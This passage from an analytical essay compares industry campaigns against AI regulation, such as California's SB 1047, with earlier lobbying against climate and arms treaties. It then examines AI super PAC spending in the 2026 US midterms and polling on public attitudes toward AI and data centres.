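Opponents of technology regulation were warning about China before the campaign against SB 1047. The AI Now Institute, which favours stronger regulation of technology companies, traces the use of these warnings against antitrust and privacy bills. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The institute replies that China was tightening its own antitrust and data protection rules. In its letter on SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz cited reporting that Chinese developers were catching up. That reporting is evidence that the US lead is narrow, but it does not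 show that safety tests on the most expensive models would end that lead.

Doubts about verification play a smaller part in disputes over domestic laws, because a state can demand documents and send auditors to a company. The closest equivalent is Lofgren's complaint that the tests were immature, since an auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests but not that the tests would detect the danger.

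AI researchers in 2024 had no consensus on catastrophic risk comparable to the one on climate change during the Kyoto debate, when a small group of scientists challenged the IPCC's findings. There were distinguished scientists on both sides of the AI debate. The record of SB 1047 contains nothing like the API's 1998 plan to recruit and train dissenting scientists.

The coalitions against SB 1047 were mostly open about who ran them. Y Combinator put its name to the start-ups' letter, and reporters could attribute the website to Andreessen Horowitz. The 2021 dispute over antitrust bills was closer to the use of front groups against Kyoto. Twelve former security officials warned that the bills would help China, and the AI Now Institute cites a Politico investigation that found all twelve had ties to groups funded by or linked to large technology companies. Critics of SB 1047 alleged that big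 AI companies were behind it, but those companies opposed the bill.

Calls for delay appear throughout these cases. Lofgren wanted further study, supporters of pre-emption promised a national standard, and European companies asked for a pause. Such calls are more credible when they include a specific alternative. Wiener complained in July 2024 that he had received no detailed proposal from either investor. Newsom did keep his promise of another measure, later signing a weaker replacement for the bill he had vetoed.

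Campaigners for AI rules also use crisis framing, but they describe the technology itself as the danger. SB 1047 began with a warning that AI could help create weapons of mass destruction, and Wiener told the investors that the time to act was now. Shaw and colleagues want limits "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints". Both sides ask the public to act on a forecast. Opponents say regulation will give China the lead, and supporters say a lack of regulation will allow a disaster. A frightening forecast isn't necessarily false, but a legislator could reasonably ask both sides how likely the outcome is and how much the bill would change it.

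### Where the comparison fails

Opponents of the SALT II treaty needed 34 senators to block it, while opponents of California's SB 1047 needed to persuade either the governor to veto it or 40 of the Assembly's 80 members to withhold their votes. A campaign aimed at a governor may consist mostly of private meetings, which leave less evidence than a Senate debate. A company that defeats a bill in California may also have to campaign against a similar one in New York or Illinois.

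The regulated companies are also more divided than the sponsors of the Kyoto campaign were. Anthropic helped to weaken SB 1047 and then cautiously supported it. It also endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ten-year ban on state laws. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and sought federal pre-emption of state laws, but welcomed New York's amended law. The closest parallel is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which chemical companies supported after helping to shape its inspection rules. A regulated company's support may show that a law is workable, that it is weak, or that it will cost a competitor more.

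AI also changes faster than missiles or power stations. In August 2024, Lofgren could call catastrophic risks from AI hypothetical with little evidence against her. By 2026, Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control, described an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Finding flaws is not the same as attacking a power grid, and the discovery does not show that SB 1047 would have prevented anything. But the evidence about AI can change between a bill's defeat and the next legislative session, so an opponent who was right one year may be wrong the next, as may a supporter who chose a fixed threshold.

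## Election spending and public opinion on AI in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, a month after the Senate voted down the proposed ban on state AI laws, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation and federal pre-emption. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Both spent heavily before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, though many of the voters they reached would not have known that the spending was about AI.

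### The two networks

Leading the Future's largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million together with his wife, Anna. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) takes these figures from election filings. The network supports Democrats through one committee, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, pays for issue advertising in favour of national AI rules and began with a $10 million campaign in late 2025. Election filings leave out most of what such non-profits spend on issue advertising.

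Public First has a similar structure. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First Action is the non-profit. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the network. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the non-profit in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

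*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. News reports often call Public First Anthropic's super PAC, which oversimplifies the relationship. A restricted gift still helps with elections indirectly, because it pays for other work that other donors would otherwise have to fund. Public First Action does not name its other donors, so outsiders cannot calculate Anthropic's share.

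The networks' positions are also closer than their slogans. Both accept some rules, especially to protect children online. They mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state law.

Published figures for Leading the Future's funds vary widely. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but two months later Michigan Public put the total at just over $75 million. Some of the larger sum had probably been promised but not yet paid, since NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as committed and Brockman later backed out of a second gift of $25 million. Some may also have gone to the non-profit.

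Some of the money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

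Leading the Future borrowed its method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. According to Sledge, Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who favoured rules the companies disliked, and rewarded allies in both parties. It spent tens of millions of dollars this way in 2024. Few people choose a member of Congress because of cryptocurrency, so its commercials were usually about other subjects.

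The AI networks could do the same. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Its closest reference was to technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

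An advertisement like this can help elect an ally without changing anyone's mind about AI, so a poll on AI regulation would not detect that effect. It can also influence politicians who never appear in it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who leads Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed SB 1047, says Leading the Future wanted other politicians to see that anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. He says Public First wanted them to see that they could count on its support. Both messages concern the opposition or support a legislator can expect at the next election, whatever voters think of AI.

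### The New York primary

Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act as a member of the New York State Assembly. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Some of its advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration authorities. Manhattan Democrats were more likely to object to that job than to a law on AI safety. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's backers.

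Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Rogelberg gives $19 million, which includes other super PACs that favour AI safety rules. Sledge reports that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for and against him, which implies about $13 million from Public First. On any of these counts, considerably more AI money went to supporting Bores than to opposing him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

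Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

Leading the Future may have taken some votes from Bores, but it helped to elect Lasher, who also supports regulation. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so Democrats who wanted strict AI laws could vote for him instead of Bores. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". NDTV Profit suggests that contributing to Bores's defeat may have been Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement, but Lasher was already expected to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him.

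The network did not celebrate the result. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), a critic named Calvin takes its silence as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. The silence is weak evidence, since the network might also have seen nothing to gain from praising Lasher's win. The result was also awkward for Public First, which had spent more than half of its primary money on the losing candidate. Kovacevich thought Public First had wanted to say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

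Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had reason to find a benefit in his defeat, but the race did get national coverage that an ordinary House primary would not have.

### The November results

According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won their elections, and two other races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were still uncalled. Leading the Future's final total is therefore between 41 and 43 wins, or 85% to 90%. Ten of the 17 candidates (59%) Public First backed won.

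These rates are weak evidence of either network's influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed people who were going to win anyway. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* lists some of them, including Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. President Trump had endorsed both, and both led their primaries in solidly Republican states. If, without the network's spending, 40 of the 48 candidates had a 98% chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance, about 43 would win on average.

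Spending on a safe seat can still make sense for a lobby, because the senator may remember who helped and take that group's calls. This spending is closer to inside lobbying than to persuading voters.

Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races. The table shows the main ones, using the results Sataua reported the next day:

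| Race | Candidate and network | Network spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican), Leading the Future and an ally | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican), Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican), Leading the Future | Over $500,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
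| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican), Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican), Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The candidates' party affiliation explains these results better than either network's money. Four of the five Republicans lost and the one Democrat won. Leading the Future was on the losing side in three races and Public First was in one, but Leading the Future had backed more Republicans. In Florida, where the networks were on opposite sides, the candidate who won had less than a third as much network money as their opponent.

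Public First's win rate understates the importance of some of its successes. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, are going to Congress. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. He was already a well-known state senator from San Francisco, so he might have won without the money.

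### Why the spending figures differ

Reports of the spending for Graham range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million. The best available figure is Sataua's $4,801,981, which comes from a tracker of election spending. It combines spending by American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC that supports data centres and has close links to Leading the Future. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives the lowest figure, which covers American Mission alone. NDTV Profit attributes "more than" $4.1 million to the network but does not explain what it counted, so that figure may be an earlier total.

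The national totals also cover different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks, in primaries |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, for the whole midterm campaign |
| Over $63 million | Public First, by its own count |

The last two figures add up to $117 million, far more than the $79 million for all AI super PACs. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News, and about $10 million on the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That leaves at least $17 million of its $54 million for other purposes, including over $2 million on the Republican Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida. The rest may include overheads and issue advertising. Public First's own figure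 probably also includes spending by its non-profit.

Either total is modest by the standards of 2026. Fairshake spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### What Americans thought of AI

Opinion of AI was negative before the networks did most of their spending. In an NBC News (2026) survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (Newsmax, *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties*, 2026). Democrats viewed AI negatively by 56% to 20%, while Republicans were split evenly at 33% each.

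Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* and *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* report voters' views from before and after that survey, and Blue Rose Research (2026) ran large online surveys over the winter. In NBC's election day exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

| Poll | Question about AI | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, November 2025 | Good or bad for society | 37% | Not given |
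| Blue Rose Research, winter 2025–26 | Optimistic or pessimistic about its long-term impact | 18% | 39% |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Benefits or risks greater | 34% | 57% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | Favourable or unfavourable | 43% | 54% |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Help or harm society more | Not given | About 67% |

No two rows of this table use the same question, so the table is weak evidence of a steady decline. The March survey also covered registered voters, while the exit poll covered only people who voted. Exit polls in individual states found less pessimism than the national one. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi said AI would hurt society. Opinion may well have worsened during 2026, but the polls are better evidence that it was negative throughout the year.

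### How wording changes the answer

In a March NBC poll on which party was better at handling AI, 20% chose Republicans and 19% chose Democrats. Most of the rest said that neither was doing a good job or that both were about the same. Six weeks later, a Fox News poll found 51% for Democrats and 46% for Republicans. The difference probably reflects the answer options more than a change in opinion. NBC accepted "neither" and "the same" as answers, while nearly everyone in the Fox poll chose a party.

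Polls differed even more on how much the issue mattered to voters. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and the subject ranked tenth of 11 issues in a Gallup poll. Yet in the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called it "crucial" and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Voters can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. The combined 56% is also well below the roughly nine in ten voters who called government corruption a major factor in the CBS News exit poll.

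The same problem affects polls about competition with China. In the April Fox News survey, US competitiveness was the only area where more people thought AI helped (38%) than hurt (32%). On privacy, 63% thought it hurt and 13% thought it helped.

People can want their country to lead in AI and also want stricter rules for it. Suppose 70% of the public say American leadership is important and 75% say they want stricter rules. At least 45% must then hold both views. If exactly 45% do, and a pollster makes everyone choose between leadership and rules, the share choosing rules could be anywhere from 30% to 75%, depending on how that 45% answer. An industry group can therefore truthfully report that most Americans want to stay ahead of China, while a safety group truthfully reports that most would choose rules over the lead. The forced choice is more useful for predicting how people would react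 to a bill that involved that trade-off. But the two sides usually disagree about whether a particular bill does, and the forced-choice question assumes that it does.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, concluded after the election that "beat China" had failed to resonate where the party needed it. She may be right, but Republicans lost ground almost everywhere, so the results can't show which of their messages failed.

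### Data centres, hacking and a Democratic year

Public anger about AI in 2026 focused on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* explains that other counts differ because some results came in late. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, and places that hold such votes are probably more opposed to data centres than most.

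Opposition was widespread elsewhere too. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Opposition to data centres is not the same as support for AI safety laws. Someone who worries about the local water supply may have no opinion on whether a company should test its models for dangerous abilities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults about data centres and let them explain their opposition in their own words. The most common concern was damage to the environment, which 28% mentioned. Quality of life was mentioned by 15% and utility bills by 10%, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

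The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the issue may have hurt Republicans. But they surveyed people only once, and many Democratic candidates were already campaigning against data centres, so some people may have decided to vote for a Democrat for other reasons and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

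CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* provides evidence that the issue of data centres often did not change how people voted. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

The wider political climate explains much of the result. In early CBS exit polls, 38% of voters approved of Trump, about three quarters were dissatisfied with the direction of the country, and more than twice as many said their finances had worsened as said they had improved. Most also thought the war with Iran was a mistake. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Miller and colleagues report that Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. With such a strong swing, an extra $500,000 for a House candidate was unlikely to make a visible difference.

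NDTV Profit also links the growing concern about AI to a series of hacks that used it. The hacks may have made warnings about AI safety more believable, but pollsters did not ask people why their views had changed.

### Persuasion, deterrence and backlash

The polls show little sign that Leading the Future made the public more favourable to AI or to light regulation. Opinion was negative in March and still negative in November. Advertising may have stopped it from falling further, but advertisements that called a candidate a Trump conservative could hardly have done so. Build American AI's issue advertising was better suited to changing opinion about AI, but these polls cannot isolate its effect.

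The money may have had more effect in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. Leading the Future spent over $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois, and $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans who all won or reached a run-off, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The network chose whom to support, so its record also reflects its skill at picking likely winners. In July 2026, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

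Deterrence is harder to measure because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act four months after Leading the Future's launch, but companies were also lobbying her directly. Some politicians were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, refused to drop his AI transparency bill under pressure from the White House and campaigned against AI super PAC money. He won his race for the state Senate.

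Winning candidates did not always adopt their sponsors' positions. Byron Donalds of Florida, after receiving more than $2 million in support, favoured state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed innovation and competitiveness in language closer to the network's, but he may have already held that view.

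Republican strategists were also warning their candidates about voters' anger. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* quotes an internal memo in which the party's Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Jon Husted, the Republican senator for Ohio, lost to Sherrod Brown even though a cryptocurrency super PAC had spent $55 million against Brown. The committee predicted that if data centres were blamed for a defeat, other politicians would avoid them. It had some reason to blame a local issue instead of its own party's president, but the memo shows that party officials were worried before the vote.

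The clearest signs of a backlash come from the industry's own donors. Brockman withdrew his second $25 million after the Bores race, when OpenAI employees objected strongly. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October. The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In June, activists opposed to the industry launched another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, explicitly to counter groups like Leading the Future.

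It is less certain that voters punished candidates for accepting the help. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. But Building the Future joined that race in the final weeks because Graham already looked vulnerable, so its support cannot explain her initial weakness.

Leading the Future may have retreated from competitive races because of the backlash, as several people told Sledge, or because it planned to concentrate on primaries, where it thought its money had more effect. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and that a president who favours light regulation could still veto it.
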